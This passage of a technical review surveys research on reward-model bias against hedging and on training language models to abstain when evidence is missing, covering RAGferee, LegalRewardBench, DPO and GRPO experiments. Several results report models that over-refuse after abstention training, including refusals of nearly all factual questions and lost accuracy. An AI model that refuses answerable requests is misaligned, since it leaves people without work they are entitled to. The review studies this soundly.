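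The bias probably comes in part from human preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined the public datasets behind the DeBERTa reward model, one of the five that Fein and colleagues later tested. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model favored plain text far more strongly, giving plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the standard formula for converting reward scores to preferences, a gap of 5.9 means that people would prefer the plain version more than 99% of the time. The openings were unusual inputs because they contained no answer, so the gap may differ in size for full responses.

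Reward models also favour confidence expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to chosen and rejected responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether the response was chosen or rejected. Models stated high confidence more often after training with human feedback than before it.

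### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the reward model. Just before computing a score, the model represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, called activations. The score is usually a weighted sum of these activations, and the correction changes them before the sum.

First, Fein and colleagues run at least 500 example answers from each question set through the reward model, each in a hedged and a direct version, and record the activations $h$ at the last token. They then average the activations for each version, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

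$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{direct}} \rVert}$$

The vector $p$ is the direction in which a hedge moves the activations on average. For every new response, they measure how far its activations extend in this direction and subtract that part:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the subtraction is complete. The reward model then computes the score from $h_{\text{new}}$.

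A toy reward model has two activations. The first is 1 if the answer is correct, the second is 1 if it contains a hedge, and the score is twice the first minus three times the second. A direct wrong answer scores 0 and a hedged correct one scores −1, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The direction $p$ here is the second activation. With it removed, correct answers score 2 and wrong ones score 0, whether or not they are hedged.

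If the score is a weighted sum, removing the direction completely makes hedged and direct versions score the same on average on the examples used to find it. The average penalty for hedging will therefore almost certainly be much smaller on similar questions. On the test questions, the loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

To see which answers the reward models preferred hedged, Fein and colleagues divided the questions by whether the reward model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one when neither was hedged. The table shows, for each group of MMLU questions, how often the reward model preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version.

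| Reward model | Ranked correctly: before, after | Ranked wrongly: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1%, 58.3% | 48.6%, 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5%, 62.7% | 95.4%, 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8%, 69.6% | 98.7%, 49.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8%, 75.1% | 82.3%, 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7%, 65.4% | 98.6%, 33.7% |

Before the correction, the Skywork models almost always preferred the direct version, whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly. Afterwards, all five mostly preferred the direct version when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they had not. This pattern held on most of the other sets. On the mathematics questions, though, the two larger Skywork models still preferred the direct version slightly more than half the time when they had ranked the answers wrongly.

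Removing the direction stops hedges from affecting scores in the toy model, but hedges still affected scores in the real reward models, and the effect tracked the reward model's own success. The activations probably already held some information about whether a hedge suited the answer, which a large, uniform penalty had masked.

The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, although DeBERTa lost about 2 points. But complete removal can make some models worse. Fein and colleagues applied the same method to labels of low, medium and high confidence, and measured how well the label a reward model preferred for a correct answer matched its success in picking that answer. With complete removal, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation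 unchanged. Developers therefore have to tune the removal strength $\alpha$ for each reward model.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, an overlapping group (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with a penalty on long responses. Its responses got shorter, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved the training pressure elsewhere. Fein and colleagues tested their hedging correction only on fixed responses, so its effect on a policy in training is unknown.

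### Training with stated confidence

Leng and colleagues instead change the training, using two methods that modify PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In both, the policy states its confidence after answering.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. It takes ordinary preference pairs and makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response. The training loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

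$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c^{\text{high}}) - r(y_c^{\text{low}})\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(y_r^{\text{low}}) - r(y_r^{\text{high}})\big)$$

The reward model thus learns to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen responses, and low above high on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the confidence statement, obtains the score $\hat r$ of the remaining response and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. If $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the policy receives

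$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 with 90% confidence and 1.1 with 10%. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 with 90% confidence and 0.9 with 10%.

Leng and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions directly, the gap was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at 76 to 77%. But stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance. In this test, PPO-M and PPO-C seem mainly to have lowered stated confidence overall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating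 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Before reinforcement learning, they stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. A reward for calibration reduced the average gap, but confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values for both right and wrong answers.

Neither of Leng and colleagues' methods requires correctness labels, which makes them easier to apply but also limits them. PPO-M uses being the chosen response as a proxy for correctness, and PPO-C uses a reward above the recent average, although reward scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives low scores to answers to one kind of question, PPO-C trains the policy to express doubt about even good answers to it.

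### Doubt about the answer and gaps in the evidence

Fein and colleagues used question sets without supporting passages, so a reward model could rank the answers correctly only from what it had learned or could work out. After the correction, the model's preference for hedging varied with its ability to rank the answers correctly. That ability is different from judging whether a supplied passage supports an answer.

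Scoring confident correct answers highest, then hedged correct, hedged wrong and confident wrong ones, has the same limit as penalizing wrong answers, because the score depends on whether an answer is true and not on whether the evidence supports it. Suppose the four scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and there are nine blue bicycles for every red one. When the sentence that gives the bicycle's color is removed, a confident "Blue" still averages 2.7, while a hedged "Blue" averages 1.9.

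A paired test for hedging would keep the answer the same and remove only the evidence. The evaluator should prefer "Blue" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's blue" when the passage includes the sentence giving the colour of Jon's bicycle, and the reverse when that sentence is removed. A corrected reward model might pass this test because the colour appears only in the passage, so removing the sentence may increase the model's uncertainty. It is more likely to fail on facts it has already learned, such as what "mTOR" stands for, because removing them from the document need not make it less certain.

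Judges sometimes fail to grade by the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference supplied. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, which suggests that the judge's own knowledge caused the errors. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse, but it infers this from how GPT-5.2 answered questions, so the GPT-5 result is more direct evidence about judging.

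Models' unprompted hedges don't track missing information well either. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) asked five open models 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version without the key reference. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

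Training such models with a corrected reward model might make them hedge more often when they are likely to be wrong, but it would not necessarily teach them to notice when a passage is missing information. The projection only removes information from the reward model's activations, so it cannot make the reward model compare the answer with the passage if it never learned to do so.

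## Preference data that teaches an evaluator to check the evidence

Ordinary preference data seems to contain few or no justified abstentions. Two methods add them deliberately. Coman and colleagues used their RAGferee method to convert a set of web-search questions into 4,000 training pairs. In September 2026, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, by Franzone, Noël and colleagues, introduced LegalRewardBench, which includes each legal question with and without the passage that answers it.

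### Removing the evidence and keeping the topic

RAGferee starts from MS MARCO, a dataset of about 800,000 questions, each with ten short web passages and a record of which passages contributed to the answer. About 38% of the questions are labeled "No Answer Present". Coman and colleagues discarded these as too easy and instead made their examples of justified abstention from questions that did have answers.

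They looked up each passage's web address in a separate collection of about 10 million documents. If they could not find the document behind a contributing passage, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. Related passages often remained, so the context stayed on topic but lacked evidence the answer needed. An evaluator cannot recognise such a case just by checking whether the passages are on topic.

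In the legal study, four language models were asked 100 questions with contexts that lacked the supporting passage. They abstained in 95.0% of responses when the contexts held random passages, 74.0% when a keyword search had picked the passages, and 73.8% when a semantic search had. Related passages produced about five times as many failures to abstain as random ones. Using related passages also makes preference pairs easier to collect, because each pair needs an unsupported answer to reject, and models seldom write one when the passages are obviously irrelevant.

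RAGferee's relabelling rule is rough because it labels a question "unanswerable" when any contributing passage is missing, even if another one remains and gives the answer by itself. The data may therefore reward some abstentions where the evidence is sufficient.

Fifteen open models then responded to the questions, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled whether each response attempted an answer, whether the answer addressed the question, and whether the passages supported each sentence. For an answerable question, the chosen response had to address the question and be supported by the passages, while the rejected one failed one of these requirements. For an unanswerable question, the chosen response abstained and the rejected one attempted an answer.

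Coman and colleagues also balanced the shares of chosen and rejected responses that came from each model. If one model had written most of the chosen responses, a reward model could have learned to recognise that model's style. In the final set, each model supplied between 6.1 and 7.3% of the chosen responses and between 5.6 and 8.7% of the rejected ones.

The resulting dataset had 5,000 pairs, 500 of them with unanswerable questions, so the 4,000 training pairs included about 400 in which an abstention was preferred. An abstention could also be the rejected response in some of the other pairs, because a refusal doesn't address an answerable question.

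Nobody compared DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments, and at least one published pair is odd. Its question is how Oprah Winfrey built schools, but the passages are about the graduates of her academy. The chosen response copies the passages word for word, without answering the question or pointing out that the passages don't answer it.

### The loss and what it taught

The formula that converts score differences into preference probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Training a reward model with it means minimising the loss

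$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here the prompt $x$ contains both the question and the retrieved passages.

Suppose a reward model scores an unsupported answer 2 points above the abstention that should win. The loss on that pair is 2.13, compared with 0.13 if the scores were reversed. The loss changes with the score difference at a rate of $1-\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, which is 0.88 for the wrongly ranked pair and 0.12 for the correctly ranked one. A reward model that initially scores answers well above abstentions therefore gets its largest corrections from the unanswerable questions, which may be why about 400 of them were enough to change its behaviour.

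Coman and colleagues trained four reward models and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, where existing reward models had discrimination gaps of at most 15.6 points. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark's two refusal splits and the discrimination gap for training with and without the retrieved passages.

| Reward model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Gap | Gap, trained without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
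| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92.8% | 66.4% | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 92.0% | 82.8% | 74.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 92.8% | 71.2% | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 92.4% | 81.6% | 74.0 | −12.8 |

The 24-billion-parameter model and Skywork-v0.2-8B had nearly the same accuracy on answerable questions, but Skywork chose the abstention in only 8.0% of unanswerable pairs. The larger model's gain on unanswerable questions therefore did not come from a general shift towards choosing abstentions.

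One answerable item asks how to be a zero-bug programmer, and its context is a short reply advising the reader not to code at all. The better response repeats this advice, while the worse one declines to answer because the context lacks detailed methods. The 24-billion-parameter model chose the better response, but the version trained without passages chose the worse one.

Training without passages lowered overall benchmark accuracy from 70–75% to 52–57%. The missing passages may not explain the whole drop, because Coman and colleagues also stopped using the factual-support labels when they built those pairs. But the unanswerable pairs never depended on those labels, and accuracy on the unanswerable split still fell to 7–25%. Preference pairs with good abstentions are evidently not enough if the reward model is trained without the passages that justify abstaining.

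The method needs little data. Reward models trained on 500 pairs beat most existing ones on the benchmark, and those trained on 1,000 beat all of them. Accuracy peaked at 4,000 pairs. The same pairs also improved judges that read both responses and name the better one. Mistral-Nemo's consistent accuracy (25% by chance) rose from 24.8% to 77.6% on the answerable split and from 12.0% to 70.0% on the unanswerable one.

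On RAG-RewardBench's pairs about requests for harmful or private information, however, the four RAGferee models chose the preferred response in only 48 to 52% of pairs, no better than chance. Skywork-v0.2-8B chose it in 85.8% in the same run. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents, the RAGferee models' accuracy rose to between 81 and 94%. Coman and colleagues had filtered harmful questions out of the training data, so it contained no refusals of such questions. The models probably did poorly because they learned to favour whatever the documents support, including private details that a response should withhold. An evaluator for general use would need training data that includes both refusals of harmful requests and abstentions when the evidence is insufficient.

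### One hundred legal questions

Franzone and colleagues show a reward model the same question with and without its evidence, which RAGferee never does. They took 100 questions that experts had written about a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. The questions share few words with their supporting passages, so keyword matching does not reveal the answer.

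Each question appears in six contexts of ten passages each. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors (passages that do not answer the question), and the other three contain ten distractors. Within each group, one context has random distractors, one has distractors that share keywords with the question, and one has distractors similar in meaning to it. Because every context has ten passages, an evaluator can't use the number of passages to tell whether the supporting one is present. The guide often covers one subject in neighbouring sections, so a distractor on the same topic as the supporting passage might have supplied the missing evidence. Franzone and colleagues therefore excluded all passages from that topic when choosing distractors.

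Four open models answered every question in every context, which produced 2,400 responses. A judge labelled each response, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences:

- If the context contains the supporting passage, an attempted answer beats an abstention. Between two attempted answers, the rule compares support from the context, then legal correctness, then completeness, and stops at the first difference.
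- If the context lacks the supporting passage, an abstention beats an attempted answer. The rule ignores everything else, even whether the answer is true.

In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the supporting passage, a court "may" excuse someone from the jury once it is convinced that they could not judge the case without bias. One model replied that the context was insufficient, and the rule rejects this refusal. Another answered no, because the passage permits the court to excuse the juror but doesn't require it.

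This abstention is wrong but plausible, because the passage only implies, through the word "may", that the judge is free to keep the juror. The label is correct only if the supporting passage settles the matter, and some other section might impose a duty. The supporting passage may not settle every question in the data. When the models were given only that passage, they attempted an answer just 81.2% of the time, so either they were often too cautious or some passages do not fully answer their questions. Legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers but did not check the preference pairs.

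The rule produced 1,220 pairs. An abstention lost to an answer in 610 of them and won in 347, and most of the rest compared two answers. In the training portion, abstentions won 37% of their comparisons with answers, so an evaluator that always preferred abstentions, or always preferred answers, would fit those pairs poorly.

Three more judges relabelled all the responses. Franzone and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

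$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

| Label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the response abstained | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Support from the context | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Kappa for support is low partly because 86% of the answers were labeled "fully supported", so judges would often agree by chance. Still, four capable models often disagreed about whether an answer was supported, which a faithful evaluator has to assess. The preference between abstaining and answering avoids this problem because the only label it needs is whether a response abstained, which was almost undisputed. Whether it should have abstained follows from how Franzone and colleagues built the context.

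### Direct preference optimisation

Franzone and colleagues trained their evaluators with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed this method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method begins with the best possible policy under the drift penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

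The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward function. $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

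$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising it raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the starting model.

Franzone and colleagues use the trained model as an evaluator by computing the log-probability it gives each response and counting the more probable response as preferred. This score differs slightly from the reward that DPO trains, which depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the starting model. Suppose that for the bicycle passage without its deciding sentence, training raises the probability of "This cannot be determined" from 10 to 40% and lowers that of "Blue" from 90 to 60%. The DPO reward is then higher for the abstention, because its probability quadrupled,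 but the log-probability is still higher for "Blue". The evaluator's choices therefore depend on both the preference pairs and the starting model's probabilities.

The simpler alternative is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. Franzone and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 2,540 pairs, using the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral-8B. This comparison used a version of the legal pairs with rewritten responses.

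| Test | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal pairs, rewritten | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

Imitation makes the chosen response more probable but doesn't prevent the rejected response from becoming more probable too. A model can learn to write "the context is insufficient" and still assign a higher probability to an invented answer. DPO trains the difference in probability between the two responses, which is also what the test measures.

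The comparison probably exaggerates DPO's advantage, because the imitation loss covered every token of the prompt as well as the response. A legal prompt contained ten passages and the response was often under a hundred tokens, so the model spent most of its training learning to predict legal text. Computing the loss on the response alone would have given a stronger baseline.

### Length as a shortcut

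Abstentions are usually short. On the unanswerable legal items, the preferred abstention averaged 11.9 tokens and the rejected answer 104.3. On the answerable items where an abstention was rejected, the abstention averaged 10.6 tokens and the preferred answer 93.9.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and each token lowers it. If every token had a probability of 0.8, a 12-token abstention would score −2.7 and a 104-token answer −23.2. The abstention would score about 20 points higher solely because it is shorter. An evaluator that chose the shorter response would be right on nearly all the unanswerable pairs and wrong on nearly all the answerable ones, just like an evaluator that always prefers abstention.

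Length also distorts DPO training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which chosen responses were, on average, only slightly longer than rejected ones. In one dataset, the averages were 79.6 and 75.7 tokens. Models trained with DPO nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. In the legal pairs, by contrast, rejected responses to unanswerable items are nine times as long as chosen ones.

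One remedy is to change the formula. Park and colleagues added a length-difference term to the loss, which brought response lengths much closer to the starting model's. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. But Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19 to 37% of the variation in the implied reward in 11 of 12 settings with a length penalty. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), dividing by length significantly lowered the method's scores on two chat benchmarks.

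Franzone and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens when scoring the legal pairs, but their main remedy was to change the data by having Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. The model expanded the preferred abstentions into two or three sentences explaining what the context lacks, and it replaced one-word answers such as "No" with slightly longer answers that were still incomplete. On answerable items, it was instructed to ignore the context and replace the rejected refusals with confident answers from general knowledge.

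The table shows Ministral-8B's accuracy on the rewritten legal pairs after training on different data. The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Original legal | 61.9% |
| General and original legal | 66.0% |
| Rewritten legal | 81.8% |
| General and rewritten legal | 84.9% |

The improvement from 59.3% to 84.9% is large, but the rewriting removed half of the paired test. On answerable items, a supported answer is now paired with an unsupported answer instead of a refusal, so the refusal in the juror example would disappear. In the rewritten legal set, abstention is the preferred response in practically every pair that includes one, so an evaluator that always preferred abstentions would rank nearly all those pairs correctly. The 84.9% is therefore not evidence that the evaluator rejects false abstentions.

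The same model also rewrote the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from the evaluator recognising that model's style. On ContextualJudgeBench, which was not rewritten, Ministral-8B scored 73.7% after training with the original legal pairs and 72.7% with the rewritten ones. If the rewriting had mainly improved Ministral-8B's ability to check evidence, one would expect a higher score with the rewritten pairs.

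The general pairs still contain refusals ranked below good answers, and ContextualJudgeBench still tests for such refusals. The models in this table were trained on the general and legal pairs together.

| Model | Answerable: before, after | Unanswerable: before, after | Gap: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 90.5%, 92.9% | 32.0%, 42.0% | 22.5, 34.9 |
| Phi4-mini | 81.8%, 90.9% | 30.0%, 54.0% | 11.8, 44.9 |
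| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8%, 93.2% | 20.0%, 60.0% | 1.8, 53.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 93.0%, 93.0% | 32.0%, 68.0% | 25.0, 61.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.4%, 93.0% | 30.0%, 78.0% | 4.4, 71.0 |

These gaps are better evidence than the legal score because accuracy rose or held steady on both splits. But they come from about 50 pairs per split, and the models had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark, so they could have learned differences between the two splits, such as context length. RAGferee's reward models reached similar gaps without training on that benchmark, so their result is a stronger sign that preference data can teach an evaluator to use the evidence.

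The training length limit may also have held the legal models back. The runs limited each example to 1,024 tokens, but contexts in the benchmark's answerable split average 1,444. The models probably trained on many examples with truncated contexts, which makes it much harder to learn whether a context is sufficient.

### Checking sufficiency first

Both recipes determine whether a question is answerable before comparing any responses. The finished evaluator must infer this from the context and weigh it against everything else about the responses in a single score.

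A developer could also keep the two steps apart when scoring. A checker would read only the question and the context and decide whether the context is sufficient. Abstention would win if the context is insufficient. Otherwise any abstention would lose, and a reward model would rank the answers. The checker does not receive the responses, so their length and style cannot influence it. Its mistakes are also easy to measure against labelled contexts.

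An evaluator that checks the evidence could combine two existing tools, a judge that detects abstention and a labeller that detects whether the context is sufficient. Judges agree almost perfectly on whether a response abstained, and Joren and colleagues' sufficient-context labeller matched human labels on 93% of difficult items. If the labeller were equally accurate on answerable and unanswerable questions, the combined evaluator would prefer abstention on 93% of unanswerable items and 7% of answerable ones, a gap of 86 points. RAGferee's best gap was 74.8 points, but it was measured on different items, so the comparison is rough.

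Asking one judge to do everything in a single prompt seems to work less well, since even o1 consistently chose the justified abstention less than half the time.

The drawback of a separate check is that if it wrongly classifies a context as insufficient, every correct answer to that question is ranked below "this cannot be determined", however well the passage supports it. A softer version would use the checker's estimated probability $s$ that the context is sufficient, giving a well-supported answer a reward of $s$ and an abstention $1-s$. The preference would still reverse at $s = 0.5$, but the difference in reward would be small when $s$ is near that point. Contexts that answer only part of a question would need a separate check for each part.

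### From ranking responses to writing them

Neither group has shown that a policy trained with its evaluator abstains at the right times. Coman and colleagues leave the use of their reward models in policy training as an open question. Franzone and colleagues tested how their models rank given responses, not what the models write.

A reward model that ranks answers well may still be a poor training signal for reinforcement learning. RAGferee's 24-billion-parameter model preferred the unsupported answer in 18.4% of pairs where the question was unanswerable from the evidence. If those errors are concentrated in one kind of question, such as questions the reward model can answer without the evidence, reinforcement learning will teach the policy to keep answering those questions when it should abstain.

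Models trained with DPO are already policies, so researchers could test them by having them answer the questions. However, the models may rarely abstain even if they have learned to rank abstentions above unsupported answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, explains that DPO can lower the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the chosen one. Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability of abstaining, a 60% probability of giving the rejected unsupported answer, and a 30% probability of giving other unsupported answers. After training, these might be 12%, 8% and 80%. The model now ranks the abstention above the rejected answer, but it abstains only 12% of the time.

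Training can also make a model refuse too often. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. When people had written the chosen refusals, the model over-refused and lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model had written the refusals itself, following a special instruction. The developers attribute the difference to how improbable the human-written refusals were for the model. Training on abstentions about missing evidence could have the same effect, and a test that only ranks pairs would not reveal it.

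## Rewards that teach a model when to abstain

Training a policy and counting how often it abstains gives more direct evidence than testing how an evaluator ranks responses. Most of these training experiments compute the reward with a fixed rule, and two common kinds of rule can give different rewards for the same abstention.

A label-keyed reward depends on whether each training question is labeled answerable. If the question is unanswerable, abstaining earns 1 and any answer earns 0. If it is answerable, a correct answer earns 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn 0. A success-keyed reward doesn't require this label. It gives abstaining a higher expected reward than answering when the model would probably answer wrongly, whatever the reason.

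Take a long puzzle whose clues settle the colour of every bicycle, but which the model rarely solves. Out of eight attempts, suppose it answers correctly once, answers wrongly five times and abstains twice. Many of these experiments train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several responses to the same question. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

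Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table compares the label-keyed reward with a success-keyed reward that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Response | Number | Label-keyed: reward, advantage | Success-keyed: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1, +2.65 | 1, +2.12 |
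| Abstention | 2 | 0, −0.38 | 0, +0.71 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0, −0.38 | −1, −0.71 |

The clues in this puzzle are enough to determine the answer, so the label-keyed reward discourages abstaining, but the success-keyed reward encourages it. The opposite happens when the evidence is missing but a guess is usually right. If nine in ten bicycles are blue and the answer key still lists "Blue", the success-keyed reward discourages abstaining while the label-keyed reward encourages it.

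### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement learning without unanswerable questions affects four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. They call this loss of refusals the "hallucination tax".

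To reverse it, they built the SUM dataset (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter the training problems. The model could delete key information, make it ambiguous, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. It could leave a problem alone if no change looked natural.

In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7, from a list running up to 69. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts with 1, the erased number could also be 37, from a list running from 27 to 44. On this version, a model trained only on answerable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with SUM replied that it didn't know.

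Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that o3-mini's alterations had worked in 86.93% of cases. In data like this, some failed alterations leave the problem answerable, and a model that solves such a problem gets no reward.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems. The table compares refusals and accuracy after training with and without the SUM problems. Accuracy is the average over five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

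| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, SUM test problems | Accuracy, answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 73% | 53%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 2%, 90% | 53%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 0%, 75% | 34%, 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 0%, 1% | 49%, 47% |

Three models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems but lost 2 to 3 points of average accuracy. The Qwen models lost more, 7 to 10 points, on a set of 40 competition problems.

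The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. One likely reason is that a model has to abstain before a reward can reinforce abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, had the same problem when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It abstained on 0.03% of problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterward. When they first fine-tuned it on data with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on 39%, but its accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 66% without the fine-tuning.

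Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems also lowers accuracy more. Shi and colleagues found that when half the training set was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

Training on altered math problems also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals from 9% to 99% on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about what they don't know. But the only answerable questions they tested were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have produced the same result.

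### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing early on and then keep going. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues added a term to a label-keyed reward to discourage this. A judge reads the model's reasoning sentence by sentence and finds the first one that mentions missing information. If that is sentence $k$ of $n$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

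where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. Suppose a model notices the gap at sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains. It earns 0.625. Stopping at sentence 12 would have earned 0.917. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A plain length penalty also improved abstention, but accuracy fell by 9 points.

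Rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, with a loss of only 2 points. The part of the reward that depends on the label therefore probably accounts for much of the gain in abstention, while the added term mainly reduces computation. On unanswerable questions, the models averaged 1,261 tokens of reasoning before training, 1,170 after training with the accuracy reward, and 591 after training with the combined reward.

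### Refusing when the documents fall short

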